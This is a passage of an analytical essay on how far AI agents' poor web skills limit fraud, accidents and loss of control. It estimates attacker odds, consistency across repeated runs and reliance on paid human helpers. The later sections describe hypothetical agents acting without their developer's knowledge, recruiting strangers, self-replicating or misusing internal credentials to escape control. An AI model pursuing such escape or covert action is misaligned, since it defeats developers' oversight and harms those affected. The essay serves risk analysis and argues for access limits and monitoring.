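An attacker who doesn't care which site or person is affected can avoid this problem by spreading out the attempts. With one attempt at each of 20 unrelated sites, the chance of at least one success is 88% in all three cases. The chance would be lower if the sites shared a defense, such as the same bot-detection service, because an agent that failed on one would probably fail on the rest. Repeated attempts are therefore much less useful for getting into a particular bank account than for getting into whichever of many accounts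 is least protected.

Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each failure has a 20% chance of getting the attacker blocked. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of succeeding, an 18% chance of ending in a block, and a 72% chance of leaving the attacker free to try again. The chance of success before a block is 10/28, or about 36%, instead of 88%. How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker can start again under a new name. An agent's trouble with sign-up forms and identity checks does provide some protection here, because it makes new accounts harder to get.

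Consistency helps an agent that has to repeat the same task successfully many times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. It was about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run. If the runs were independent, with the same relationship between length and failure as before, it would have been about seven times shorter. So an agent that has managed a routine step, such as renewing a subscription, is more likely to manage it again than its average score suggests, though the steps it can't do may stop it every time.

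### People can do the remaining steps

A person can also do the steps that an agent can't. If the agent writes convincing messages but can't pass an identity check, its operator can open the account and let the agent do the rest. Benchmarks normally require the agent to finish the whole task alone, so a failed run may still include most of the work a fraudster would want done.

In their 2023 study, Kinniment and colleagues also considered agents that get help from strangers. They expected an agent asked to count the dogs in a picture to either find suitable software or delegate the job to people. They also wrote that a large population of uncontrolled agents might pay humans to commit crimes.

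Human help makes an operation slower and easier to trace. If a person has to spend five minutes on each case, they can handle only 96 cases in an eight-hour day, however many copies of the agent are running. Helpers also want to be paid, and they leave records and may go to the police. These drawbacks may matter little for a fraud with a large return on each victim, but they could rule out one that depends on reaching millions of people at almost no cost.

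An agent acting without its developer's knowledge would have a harder time than a criminal, because it would need money to pay helpers before they could help it get money. It would also have to persuade strangers to do odd jobs for an employer they couldn't meet. It could succeed, but somebody might become suspicious at any of these extra steps.

### How much protection remains

Poor web skills offer almost no protection against accidents. A user who asks an agent to shop for them has usually logged in and supplied a payment card, so the agent doesn't have to get through sign-up forms or identity checks, but it can still buy the wrong thing. Better agents will make fewer mistakes per purchase, but people will probably delegate more purchases to them. If the error rate fell from 4% to 1% while the number of purchases grew tenfold, the number of wrong purchases would rise by a factor of 2.5.

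How much an agent's weakness limits misuse depends more on the particular crime. It hinders someone who needs to get through a well-defended site repeatedly without drawing attention. It does much less to stop someone who can divide the work into short tasks, discard the failures and handle the difficult steps personally. Even the fastest agent in *ComponentBench* took 3.7 times as long as a person, but slowness isn't much of an obstacle because an attacker can run many agents at once.

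The argument that difficulty with websites limits risk is strongest for loss of control, at least for an agent that has to support itself on the open internet. Such an agent can't choose only the easy steps, and losing a single account it can't replace might end the operation. AISI also reported in 2025 that there was no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves without being told to, so lack of ability was not the only obstacle.

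But an agent could escape its developer's control without supporting itself on the open internet. An agent working inside a company may already have computing power, passwords and code tools, and could misuse them without using a website. The company could learn very little about that risk from the agent's score on a browser benchmark, so it would have to rely on limiting the agent's access and monitoring what it does.
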